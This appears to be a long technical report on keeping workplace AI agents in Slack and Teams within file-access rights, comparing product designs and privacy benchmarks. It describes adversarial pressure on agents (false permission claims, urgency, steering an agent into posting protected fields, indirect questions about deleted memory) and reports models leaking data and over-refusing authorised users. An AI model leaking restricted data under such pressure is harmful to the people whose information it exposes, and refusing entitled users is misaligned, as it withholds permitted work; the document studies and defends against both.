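For a small private channel, Glean's approach is stricter than the intersection rule. If Ana and Ben had a channel to themselves, it would allow only two of the four files they can both open. A customer complained about this on Glean's forum in *make slack option c follows with sharepoint permissions at document folder level*. Everyone in the customer's channel could open certain HR and finance documents, but Glean sometimes replied that it couldn't access them. Asking again a few minutes later might work. According to the customer, Glean's support staff said that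 public replies needed the SharePoint site to be open to everyone in the company. Glean describes the setting as using sources that everyone in the channel can view, but all its examples are of material open to the whole organisation, which supports the customer's account.

The customer refused to open the site. Other customers might agree to open theirs, and then a restriction meant to prevent leaks would have caused oversharing. The customer asked for Glean to use a document if everyone in the channel can already open it, which is very close to the intersection rule.

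Vendors tend to be even stricter about outsiders. Glean doesn't respond in channels that include external parties, and Claude Tag is off by default in channels with a Slack guest. This is sensible if the guest is a client's employee with no account in the file store. It is less useful for Dev, who has worked with the firm long enough to have access to four files. The intersection rule can take account of which files he may read, so the other three can still use the agent when he is in the channel.

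The rule doesn't protect answers the agent has already posted. Suppose the agent tells Ana and Ben the contract price in their private channel, and Chloe joins the next week. If she can read the channel's history, she can see the price, even though the agent would no longer use the contract there. Ana and Ben could start a new channel when somebody joins. Otherwise, they need to decide at the outset who might join later and count those people as readers from the first message.

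Forwarding raises the same difficulty. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), which studies systems of several agents, treats permission to share a value as specific to each recipient. An agent that emails its answer to Dev should therefore check Dev's rights, even if it has already shown the same answer to Ben. If Ben sends the answer to Dev himself, no software checks Dev's rights. But Ben could also have copied the price from the contract, so the agent has made the disclosure easier without creating a new kind of risk.

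### One fixed set of files for each channel

An administrator can avoid calculating an intersection by deciding in advance what the agent may open in each channel. Claude Tag generally works this way, and Anthropic's *How agent identity works* lists predictability as an advantage. An intersection is less predictable, because the agent stops quoting the contract the day Ana and Ben add Dev to their channel.

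For the firm's four-person channel, the administrator could give the agent access to the handbook and the project plan. This would exactly match the files that all four people can open, but only until somebody joined or a file's access list changed. A fixed grant therefore needs an owner who reviews it whenever the channel's membership changes.

Access granted for many channels at once has to be narrower than access granted for one. noreen.magsumbol (2025), in *My agent is not able to reply using the knowledge base*, reported that Rovo, the assistant from the software company Atlassian, could answer from a company's internal pages in Atlassian's own products but not in Slack. An Atlassian employee guessed that the cause was the bot account whose permissions Rovo uses in public channels, and advised giving that account access only to pages that anyone in the organisation may see. The account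 may have lacked access to pages that would have been safe to include, in which case an administrator could fix the problem in minutes.

Fixed grants suit public channels, where the organisation can't predict the readers, and scheduled posts, which aren't prompted by a question. They also suit a small team with stable membership and a few shared files. They work badly in a private channel where people come and go.

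### Private replies and separate agents

If only the asker sees the answer, the agent can safely use everything the asker may read. By default, Glean's replies in Slack are private and follow the asker's permissions, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Ana could ask about the budget in the four-person channel and get an answer based on any of her eight files, without Ben or Dev seeing it.

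The disadvantage of private replies is that nobody else can correct a mistake. The customer who complained about Glean's public replies had tried private ones and worried that people might trust a wrong answer that only they could see. Colleagues who ask the same question may also get different answers, and then argue about a decision without realising that they have read different material.

Glean lets people combine the two kinds of reply. A channel member who thinks restricted files might improve a public answer can select "Find more information". Glean then writes them a private reply, mainly about what those files add, which they can post in the thread by hand. In the firm, everyone would see the delivery date from the project plan, and Ana would also see the payment terms privately. This seems the best default for a mixed group, because the channel still gets a shared answer that people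 can check.

According to Glean, when someone posts the private part, the list of sources can show the titles and links of private documents, though not their text, to people who can't open them. If Chloe posted a harmless sentence based on the redundancy plan, a title in the source list could reveal more than the sentence.

Another option is to give each group its own agent. Ana and Chloe could have a finance agent with access to the five files they share, and Ben and Dev could have an engineering agent with access to their four. Neither agent would need to check its audience as long as its group stayed the same. Claude Tag similarly creates a separate identity for each private channel, and Anthropic says that what Claude learns there never appears in the wider workspace.

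Separate agents make sense for a few stable groups with sensitive work, such as HR or a legal team. They don't scale to every possible conversation, because four people can form 11 groups of two or more, and 20 can form more than a million. Separation can also hide material that people are entitled to see. In the synthetic conversations used in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, an agent with a separate memory for each session retrieved 74% of the permitted evidence it needed in its top five search results. With one shared memory and an audience check, it retrieved 97%.

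Groups also have to exchange information, which brings back the audience problem. If Ana asks the finance agent for a sentence about hiring and pastes it into the four-person channel, the separation no longer protects the source. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems that exchange data between users to complete tasks, found that dividing up a system moved privacy violations elsewhere instead of eliminating them. None of the arrangements tested achieved acceptable privacy. The benchmark measures whether sharing is appropriate in context, which is a broader standard than access rights, so its results don't show that separate agents are useless for enforcing access lists.

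### Letting the asker review the answer

Sometimes Ana will want to share a conclusion from a file but not the file itself. She might tell everyone that there will be no travel until June, although Ben and Dev can't see the budget behind that decision. The intersection rule would keep the agent from using the budget at all. If the system lets Ana review the answer before it appears, she can decide whether to share the conclusion.

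When a task in a Slack channel needs someone's personal connectors, Claude Tag shows that person a private prompt with three choices, according to Anthropic. "Allow" lets Claude use the connectors and post the result, though Claude asks first if the content looks sensitive. "Allow with review" holds every result until the person approves it. "Don't allow" refuses the request. People can save either of the first two choices for future tasks in every channel, and on the Enterprise plan an organisation can require review of every result or remove the option.

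Under "Allow", Claude judges whether a passage looks sensitive, and Anthropic doesn't describe any check against what the channel's members may read. Claude could miss a contract price that looks like an ordinary number in a project update. If Ana asks about the client contract in a channel with Dev, "Allow with review" at least ensures that she sees the price before Dev does.

In Teams, its workplace chat service, Microsoft uses access rights to decide whether Copilot posts an answer directly to a group chat. Copilot answers using the data of the person who asked. According to Microsoft, which offers the feature as a public preview, Copilot posts the answer directly if it comes from the web or if everyone in the chat can open the sources. Otherwise, only the asker sees it at first, and can approve or reject it. Copilot also shows the asker a preview if an answer may draw on personal memory.

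In the four-person channel, Ana would see a preview whenever an answer used any of her six files that someone there can't open. Answers from the handbook or the project plan would appear immediately. This should cause less approval fatigue than reviewing every answer, and Ana would know from each preview that at least one reader lacks access. But if she rejects an answer, Copilot posts a message to the whole chat saying it couldn't share a response. Anyone who knows how the feature works could infer that it had found something restricted.

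The preview also comes later than the consent request that Bhatt and colleagues propose, which the system would make before restricted material enters the context. In Teams, Copilot has already used the material by the time Ana sees the preview, so she has to notice what it has put into the answer. She could mistake a phrase such as "once the team is smaller", which comes from the redundancy plan, for a remark about scheduling.

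People aren't very good at noticing sensitive information in an agent's draft. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 people to write a message, such as an update to their team on Slack, and then compare it with an agent's version. The researchers had chosen agent messages that leaked sensitive information, and they didn't mention privacy until participants had made their choice. Almost half the participants (48%) preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. Harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in the participants' own drafts to 38.4% counting only those who preferred the agent's message, and to 55.0% when those who liked both were included. Many participants judged the tone and wording and overlooked what the message disclosed.

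The agent messages all contained a leak and came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current agent would leak information. It is better evidence of how reviewers behave. A reviewer who sees a fluent draft and an approve button may read the draft for style, particularly if nothing on the screen mentions access.

Prompts that ask directly for permission have limits too. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who approved each action let through about 40% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules to allow an action, ask about it or never permit it, and let through about 60%. They had mostly chosen "ask", and 133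 of the 148 excessive actions in that group went ahead after someone approved them. The study covered spending, sending, deleting and reading private data rather than posting answers in a channel, but it gives little reason to expect that a saved choice in Claude Tag will make people more careful.

Review therefore works better as an exception to the intersection rule than as a replacement for it. It suits small channels and occasional decisions to share, made by someone who knows the file and has the right to disclose it. In a busy channel where the agent answers dozens of questions a day, approval fatigue would soon return. The approval prompt could make review easier by naming the restricted file and the people who can't open it. If Ana saw that the answer used the redundancy plan, which Ben and Dev can't open, she would know what to look for before approving it.

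## Whether the model can keep information apart by itself

The intersection rule reduces the number of files the agent can use, and review takes the asker's time. It would be simpler to put all ten of the firm's files in the context, add the table of who may read what, and instruct the agent to tell each person only what that person may know. The software wouldn't need to look up a channel's members before each search. The agent could also share a conclusion from a restricted file without showing anyone the file.

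This is demanding for the model because ten files and four people make 40 combinations, 23 permitted and 17 forbidden, and each file contains many separate facts. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, applies the same standard, that every piece of private information must be appropriate for every recipient. The assistants it tested leaked substantially more private information in group conversations than in one-to-one tests.

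### One user role for several people

Chat software marks each message with a role before passing it to the model. The usual roles are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person asking and "assistant" for the model's replies. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this format has no separate roles for different people. If Ana, Ben and Dev all write in a channel, the software combines their messages under the single user role and puts a name before each part. The names reach the model as ordinary text, and nothing in the format connects Dev's name to the four files he may read.

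Developers train a model on examples that pair one request with one good answer, and then on a single score for how much people like a response. That score can't record that a reply satisfied one person but told another too much. Yang and colleagues argue that models therefore lack an explicit way to represent who is speaking and who may know what. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments support only part of it.

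### The gatekeeper test

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on a benchmark called Muses-Bench. In one of its tasks, the model is a gatekeeper for restricted content, such as a salary database. The model's instructions contain the content and the names of the people who may have it. They tell the model to give those people everything and to refuse everyone else. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the users, who talk to the gatekeeper for up to ten rounds.

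The researchers ran the task's 216 scenarios under four conditions. In one, nobody tries to trick the model. In the other three, unauthorised people falsely claim to have permission, press for an urgent answer or play a role. In the firm, Dev might say that Chloe had approved his request to see the salary table. The researchers also tried three ways of marking who was speaking, but these made little difference.

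If $v$ of $n$ unauthorised people get past the gatekeeper, and $s$ of $m$ authorised people receive what they asked for, the scores are

$$\text{privacy} = 100\left(1-\frac{v}{n}\right) \qquad \text{utility} = 100\,\frac{s}{m}$$

If the agent gives Ana the salary figures, refuses Chloe and Ben, and leaks a figure to Dev, it scores 50 on both measures. The privacy score can slightly overstate leaks because it also counts replies that announce access without revealing anything.

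| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 87.4 | 54.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol hardly ever leaked information, but it failed to serve about four in ten of the people entitled to an answer. At that rate, Ana and Chloe would soon go back to opening the salary table themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem and leaked information to unauthorised people. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but it still leaked information to about one in fifty unauthorised people.

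The average also understates the risk for a salary table, because once Dev knows what Ben earns, refusing to tell somebody else doesn't undo the leak. In a separate analysis of final replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a privacy score of 77.8, yet it leaked to at least one person in 36% of the scenarios.

Many models protected private information less well as conversations grew longer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much older model, fell from 97 to 82 by round five. In one conversation it refused an unauthorised request, but after the person invented a pretext, it gave away a secret session identifier while still insisting that direct access to the vault was prohibited. It had applied the rule to the vault but not to the information inside. A firm that tests its agent with a single improper request will not see this kind of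 failure, which could occur in a Slack thread that runs for weeks.

### What changes when the other people leave

Yang and colleagues reran the same scenarios on four models with only one person speaking, to find out how much the presence of several people mattered.

| Model | Privacy, several people | Privacy, one person | Utility, several people | Utility, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
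| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

All four models served authorised people better when nobody else was in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also leaked less when it was alone with the attacker, but the other three leaked more, perhaps because legitimate users in the conversation help keep the model to its policy.

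Training on single-user conversations therefore can't be the whole cause of leaks. It explains the refusals better, since models seem to become confused or overcautious when several people ask for the same thing. No one tested a chat format with a separate role for each person, the obvious remedy, because none of the interfaces offered one.

These results seem to conflict with *MuPPET*, where groups made leaks more common, probably because the two tests differ in who reads the reply. Muses-Bench scores the answer given to each person, whereas everyone in a *MuPPET* conversation reads every answer, so a reply that is correct for Ana becomes a leak because Dev can see it.

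The scenarios in Muses-Bench are synthetic, and a model plays all the people. Human reviewers checked 30 of the gatekeeper cases and rated their plausibility at 4.06 out of 5 on average. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since and may well do better, but a newer version doesn't always improve on both scores. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, privacy rose by 14 points and utility fell by 13.

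### Clearer instructions and confidentiality labels

Writing the rules down more carefully had mixed results when Yang and colleagues tried it, though on a different task, in which people with different levels of authority give the model conflicting instructions. They added a register of everyone's verified identity, role and authority, and a procedure for settling conflicts. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 73.7% to 68.0%. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

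The researchers also tested an external gate that let the model read only the requests from the people with the highest authority. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 49.5% to 64.8%, but Qwen3-30B did no better and possibly slightly worse. The researchers suggest that removing requests can also remove context the model needs. None of these tests measured leaks, so they aren't evidence against keeping the salary table out of the context.

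In the same task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points when job titles contradicted the stated levels of authority, which suggests that it gave some weight to seniority. The other three models didn't. A model that favours senior people might give Ana the sick-leave record because she is the finance director.

Models find rules that interact even harder to follow. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) reports that even GPT-4.1 struggled on an earlier benchmark, OrgAccess, when several access rules applied at once. The firm's table is simple compared with the rules of a company that has departments, temporary projects and exceptions.

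Writing "confidential" on the text doesn't reliably help either. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of what agents pick up while working, includes 44 cases in which a notice in the data names the only role that may see the content and forbids disclosure. When someone asked a follow-up question, only three of the ten agents leaked less in these cases than in the others. The labelled cases may have been harder in other ways, so this doesn't mean that labels cause leaks, but it gives little reason to rely on the model to obey them. A sensitivity label that makes the software withhold the file is a different and stronger measure.

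### Colleagues who keep asking

The attackers in Muses-Bench mostly follow a script. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) used attackers that adapt to what the agent says. In each of its 24 invented group chats, an agent works on a task in healthcare, law, finance or software engineering. The agent can look up a record with five protected fields, such as a patient's name, date of birth and record number. Its instructions allow it to discuss the task but forbid it to post any of those fields.

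The attackers are models posing as colleagues, either one alone or four who plan together in a private chat. Either way, they can use up to 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in total, including the four colleagues' private planning. They use one of seven approaches, such as urgency, an exchange of favours or a routine handover of work. Each model tested went through 336 runs, and a run ended as soon as the agent leaked anything. The table shows the share of runs with a leak, and how often the agent opened protected data when facing one colleague.

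| Model under pressure | Leaked to one colleague | Leaked to four | Opened protected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 95.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |

Four colleagues did no better than one at getting a model to leak information. One persistent person is enough, and the choice of model matters far more than the number of people asking. GPT-OSS-120B had a respectable privacy score of 92.2 in Muses-Bench, but leaked to a lone colleague in most of these runs. The two tests differ in many ways, but a good score in one is clearly weak evidence of how a model will do in the other.

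The most effective approach against GPT-OSS-120B, and the least suspicious, was to ask what the team should try next and steer the agent towards posting the details as the answer. This worked in 83% of runs with one attacker, compared with 50% for urgency. In the firm, Dev could tell an agent working for Chloe that an invoice doesn't match and ask whether comparing everybody's pay would help find the error.

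GLM 5.2 opened protected data in most runs and leaked it only once, so a model can read a record without revealing it. Once the model has read the data, however, a single reply can expose it. Nemotron withheld the record in two replies of one conversation, then posted all five fields in the third. Muse Glimmer usually avoided the problem by not opening the record.

The tests covered only models with downloadable weights. Everyone else in the chat was an attacker, which is unlike most offices, but the attackers couldn't invent emergencies or claim authority they didn't have, as real colleagues can. Even Muse Glimmer, which leaked nothing in the tests, might still leak on rare occasions.

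### When an agent is told to trust another agent

People will often have their own agents, and an agent may be less guarded with another agent that seems to be on the same side. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of agents in which one holds sensitive information and the other asks for help. In an office scenario, the agent asking for help is preparing a budget and needs the team's total pay. The other agent should give the total but leave out names, individual salaries and home addresses.

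The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded 1,488 conversations across 19 scenes, in settings such as offices, a Mars colony and a deep-sea expedition. They measured how often the agent revealed more than the task needed. As trust increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the rate rose from 5% to 41% for a GPT model and from 5% to 71% for the small model Llama-3-8B. Agents overshared more often in response to urgent requests (41%) than to obvious impersonation (20%), presumably because an impersonator gives the agent a reason to be careful.

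The rise is partly built into the experiment, because Xu and colleagues' high-trust setting also set the agent up to refuse less strictly and give more detail. The claim that trust also made tasks succeed more often is weaker still, because the success figures given for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are exactly the same as its rates of over-exposure. The study does show how far a setting meant to make agents cooperate can loosen their handling of data.

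Xu and colleagues tried two defences. One split the sensitive information among several agents, so that no single agent could give all of it away. The other added a guardian agent that checked replies before they went out. At the highest trust level, splitting reduced Llama-3-8B's rate from 71% to 38%, and the guardian reduced it to 36%. With either defence, over a third of the conversations still revealed too much.

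### Changing the message for each recipient

Suppose the agent sends an update on the second delivery to Ben, who is allowed to know the contract price, and Dev, who is not. A filter that deletes every price would hide the contract price from Dev, but also from Ben. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* describes a filter called RECONS that would delete the price only from Dev's copy.

RECONS first uses pattern matching and a language model to find sensitive items in a message. It then checks each item against a fixed policy that sets what the recipient may have, and changes any item the recipient may not have. It can encrypt an account number into another number of the same form, replace a name with a pseudonym, or have a model rewrite a sensitive sentence. If nothing else works, it deletes the item.

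The researchers tested the filter on messages and other outputs in 405 scenarios with several cooperating agents. Information can spread through such a system without an attack. In a hierarchy of seven agents, a protected fact reached an agent that had no right to it in about half the scenarios, because the agents passed work along.

| Filter | Forbidden items that still got through | Permitted items that survived |
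|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | – |
| Deletes everything it detects | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS leaks about as much forbidden information as the blunt filter but loses far less permitted information. However, the second column is based on only 303 permitted items, compared with more than 34,000 forbidden ones.

Of the remaining leaks, 95.5% happened because the detector missed the item. The policy step made no mistakes when the researchers checked it separately on about 2,100 items that the detector had found and whose recipient was known. So recognising sensitive information is harder than deciding who may have it. In an early test, the detector's simpler components found 85% of items such as names and addresses, but only 36% of items that are sensitive because of what they mean, such as a legal strategy or a diagnosis. Adding a language model helped in a small sample,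 but "once the team is smaller" is still the kind of phrase a detector will miss.

A check before retrieval avoids this difficulty because it depends on which file a passage comes from, not on how the passage is worded.

### Discretion where access lists are silent

Access lists can't always determine what an agent should say. Suppose Ana asks the agent to email a client about a late delivery. To do this well, the agent may need to read the project plan, the contract and some internal messages, all of which Ana can open but the client can't. The intersection rule would leave the agent with nothing to write about, while using Ana's own access rights would let it reveal the lowest price she is prepared to accept. A person or a system therefore has to judge which facts belong in the email.

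*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) tests this kind of judgement. It is based on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting, including those about who sends it, who receives it and whom it concerns. In each of 125 invented office tasks, an agent searches a user's emails, chats and meetings, then writes to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague, another department or an outsider. In the default setup, the agent finds four facts that the message needs and four that it should leave out.

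The share of messages with at least one inappropriate fact ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1 leaked less partly because it shared less overall, passing on only 53% of the facts the recipient needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% and made an inappropriate disclosure in 27.8% of messages. The models generally leaked less to outsiders than within the company, and more to managers than to subordinates, so they adjusted somewhat to the type of recipient. They were worse at judging whether a particular fact was appropriate for a particular person.

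GPT-5 leaked more sensitive information in response to ordinary requests, such as when users stressed that the task was important and asked it to be thorough. When they also listed useful sources without checking them for sensitive material, its rate of inappropriate messages nearly doubled. Despite disclosing more, it passed on fewer of the facts that the recipient needed.

GPT-5 also sent more inappropriate messages and left out more of what was needed when the researchers increased the numbers of needed and sensitive facts from one to twelve each. This is direct evidence against putting all ten files in the context and leaving the model to work out what to share.

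Neither a larger model nor a better prompt solved the problem. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones were more useful but leaked more, and extra reasoning helped GPT-5 only slightly. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of inappropriate messages from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it conveyed only 81% of the needed facts. When it was asked to reason about the sender, the recipient and each fact, 22.1% of its messages were inappropriate and it conveyed 85% of the needed facts.

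Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate the cases and judge the results, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels in 82.5–95% of cases. People disagree about discretion, so some of the "errors" may be choices a reasonable colleague would defend.

GPT-5 still withheld all the sensitive facts in about 72% of messages without being given a list of them. This discretion is useful, provided that it can only narrow what the access checks allow. If the software gives the agent only files that Ben may read, a tactless message can only tell him something he could have looked up, but if all ten files are in the context, the same lapse can tell him about the redundancy plan.

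Relying on the model to keep information apart may be good enough when an early leak would do little harm, as with a draft announcement that everyone will receive on Friday. For salaries, health records and redundancies, the firm should keep to the intersection rule. Ana's email to the client needs a different safeguard because no access list covers it. The agent can draft the email and leave out what seems out of place, but before it goes out, Ana should check that it doesn't reveal the lowest price she would accept.

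## Memory, summaries and models trained on company files

After Ana emails the client, the lowest price she would accept may still be in the agent's conversation history, in a note it saved for later and in a draft on the shared drive. She can tighten the access-control list of the file the price came from, but that list doesn't cover the copies. The firm therefore needs rules for derived data as well as for the files.

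### Copies that outlive the request

According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, as it stood in August 2026, the transcript of a Claude Tag session contains the messages Claude saw, any attached files and the data it retrieved from connected tools. If someone deletes a file they attached, Claude's copy remains. The transcripts and Claude's saved notes also remain if an administrator disconnects Claude from an outside service.

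Claude can read earlier sessions in a channel when someone asks it to look back. Suppose it reads the client contract for Ana and Ben in March, and an administrator removes the connection in April. In May, Claude could presumably still find the contract price in the March transcript.

The same problem takes a different form in each kind of copy. The table shows what can happen if Dev loses access to the technical specification but can still use the agent.

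| Copy | What it holds | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Questions, answers and often the retrieved passages | Dev rereads an old answer, or the agent reuses it |
| Long-term memory | Short notes for later sessions | The agent answers from a note |
| Search index | Passages and their embeddings | Searches return the passages until the index is up to date |
| Saved summary | A new file with its own access-control list | Dev can still open it |
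| Trained model | Patterns spread across the model's internal numbers | The model repeats or paraphrases the specification |

Deletion can also be less complete than it looks. When someone tells Claude to forget a note, Claude stops reading it, but Anthropic keeps earlier versions of the channel's memory until someone deletes all the channel's data. Anthropic has since added a setting that deletes transcripts after a set period, but the notes stay until someone removes them.

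### A summary inherits its sources' restrictions

A safe rule for a derived file is that only people who may read all its sources may read it. If $S_d$ is the set of files that went into derived file $d$, and $L_f$ is the set of people who may read file $f$, then

$$L_d = \bigcap_{f \in S_d} L_f$$

This extends the idea behind the intersection rule from live answers to stored text. Suppose Ana asks the agent to compare the unfinished features with the money left, and it uses the technical specification (file 3) and the budget (file 5). Ana, Ben and Dev may read the specification, and Ana and Chloe may read the budget. Only Ana may read both files, so only she may read the stored comparison.

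$S_d$ should include every file that was in the agent's context when it wrote the text, including files the text doesn't mention. The budget may have influenced a sentence such as "the last two features will probably wait", even though it contains no figures. If Ana wants a summary that Ben and Dev can read, the agent should write it in a new context without the budget.

The rule soon becomes very restrictive. The firm's ten files form 45 possible pairs. For 19 of these pairs, only one person would be allowed to read a summary of both files, and for eight, nobody would. The budget and the code notes, for example, have no reader in common. An agent using one person's access rights could not combine them, but an agent with its own account might, and it should then refuse to save the result.

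Restrictions also build up from one document to the next. If the agent uses Ana's comparison to write a quarterly report, and the quarterly report to write an annual one, both reports are also restricted to Ana. This happens even if the annual report takes only a delivery date from the comparison, and everyone can find that date in the project plan. Unless someone can loosen the restrictions, staff will start copying text into new documents by hand, and the software will no longer have a record of where the text came from.

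### Keeping track of sources

To apply the rule, the system needs a provenance record for each derived file, listing its sources, the agent that wrote it, the person the agent was working for and the time it was written. If a source is itself a summary, the system has to follow that summary's record back to the original files. Nobody should be able to edit these records, since removing the budget from the list of sources would let Ben and Dev read the comparison. Source names can also be sensitive, so the system should show the full record only to people who may read every source.

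It is safer for the system to work out the list of readers each time someone opens the file than only once, when the agent saves it, because a saved list would go out of date. Suppose the agent writes a status report from the project plan and the technical specification, both of which Ana, Ben and Dev may read. If the firm removes Dev from the specification's list, he immediately loses access to the report. If a new engineer gains access to both sources, they can read the report too.

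Drive and SharePoint treat a saved summary as an ordinary file with its own permissions. The agent's software would therefore have to set those permissions and update them whenever the permissions on a source file changed. If it updates them only overnight, Dev could read the report for up to a day after losing access to the specification. The firm can't recall a copy that Dev has downloaded or received by email. If someone has deleted a source file, the system has no permissions to check and should withhold the summary until a person decides who may read it.

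Someone also has to be able to make exceptions. As with live answers, that should be someone who may share the restricted source. Ana would need approval from someone who may share the budget to show Ben her comparison, and from someone who may share the specification to show it to Chloe. The approval should cover only one version and named readers, because next month's comparison may contain more sensitive figures.

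The agent often won't need approval if it writes a second version from fewer sources. It could also remove the sensitive parts and share the rest, but the tests of RECONS showed that a model can easily miss a sensitive phrase. Someone with the right to share the source should check the redacted version before anyone else sees it.

### Memory for a person, a channel or an organisation

An agent's notes are derived data too, but few products record which files each note came from. Most instead limit where the agent can use a note. OpenAI's workspace agents keep separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and don't use ChatGPT memory in Slack or Slack memory in ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's documentation of 4 December 2026, Claude Tag keeps notes for each channel and each one-to-one conversation, and also has workspace notes that it reads in every channel.

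| Memory kept for | OpenAI's workspace agents | Claude Tag | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Work in ChatGPT | One-to-one messages | The person loses access to the source but keeps the note |
| A channel | Work in Slack | Channel notes | Members who can't open the source, or who join later, benefit from the note |
| An organisation | No such memory described | Workspace notes, saved from public channels | Everyone who can use the agent benefits from the note |

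Keeping a separate memory for each person is safest, because what the agent learns while helping Ana can't appear in an answer to Dev. But each colleague then has to teach the agent the same things. If Ana tells it that the client has moved the second delivery to June, it may still give Ben the old date the next morning.

Channel memory solves this, but it lets everyone in the channel read every note. In Claude Tag, anyone in a channel can ask Claude to list what it has saved there, and can also change or delete it. People who join later can see the notes, just as they can see old messages, so someone should check the notes before adding a new member.

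Making a private channel public is even riskier. In July 2026, Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* said that Claude would stop reading the notes it had saved while the channel was private. By December the rule had changed, and the notes now stay with the channel and Claude continues to use them. This weakens Anthropic's earlier assurance that what Claude learns in a private channel never appears in the wider workspace. Administrators should clear a private channel's notes before making the channel public.

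When a public channel becomes private, workspace notes that Claude saved while it was public stay available everywhere until an organisation's owner deletes them. Workspace memory is therefore best kept for conventions such as report formats.

Files attached to an OpenAI agent raise a similar problem, because everyone who uses the agent shares the same copies. A builder can attach up to 10 GB of files to each agent. If Ana attaches the budget to an agent and shares the agent with Ben, it can answer his questions from her copy even if the access-control list on the original doesn't allow him to read it.

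Saving less reduces all these risks. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace where colleagues share task settings, finished documents or code, and their version history. It never stores transcripts, so the rest of the conversation can't leak through it. However, people with viewing rights can ask questions about the data behind a document, so the data still needs its own access check.

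### Shared memory with the model as gatekeeper

A shared memory can hold notes for people with different access rights if something decides which notes each person may use. The benchmark *GateMem* (2026) tests how well agents do this. In its office scenarios, about 18 people add facts to one memory over some 240 messages, and some later ask the agent to delete a fact. The agent is given the rules and the identity of the person asking. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 in these scenarios.

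| How the agent remembers | Permitted questions answered properly | Restricted information mishandled | Deleted information mishandled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Search that uses the access policy | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| Mem0, a separate memory system | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

The last two columns slightly overstate leaks, because they also count replies that take the wrong kind of action without revealing anything. Even so, no method is close to safe for a salary table. Using the access policy helped in the office scenarios without reducing usefulness. In the medical scenarios, it reduced mishandled restricted information from 25.0% to 10.9%, but also reduced the share of permitted questions answered properly from 64.8% to 37.1%.

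Indirect questions were the easiest way to get agents to reveal deleted information. In one medical scenario, a pharmacist asked whether a deleted instruction had been to ask for a particular manager after 6 pm. An agent that answered "yes" would reveal the instruction without quoting it.

Newer models may do better, but shared memory would still need access control even if they scored well. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), another study of memory shared between users, warns that low leakage in its own tests doesn't justify going without it.

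Fixed checks are more dependable. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between users to searches over a shared pool of notes. In experiments with synthetic users, any one of three measures blocked this route: a separate store for each user, a filter on each note's owner, or an ownership check on the notes a search returned. But all three restrict each note to its owner, so colleagues can't share what the agent has learned.

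### Collaborative Memory

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose a design that allows some sharing by splitting memory into two parts. Notes in the private part are available only to the user whose request produced them, while the shared part holds notes that may help others. When an agent finishes a piece of work, separate rules determine what to save in each part. A rule for the shared part can require a language model to remove names or rephrase sensitive details before saving.

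Each note has a permanent provenance record of when the system created it, which user and agents contributed, and which resources they used. A resource can be a database, a document collection or a tool. When agent $a$ helps user $u$ at time $t$, it may use note $m$ only if

$$\text{agents}(m) \subseteq \text{agents}(u,t) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{resources}(m) \subseteq \text{resources}(a,t)$$

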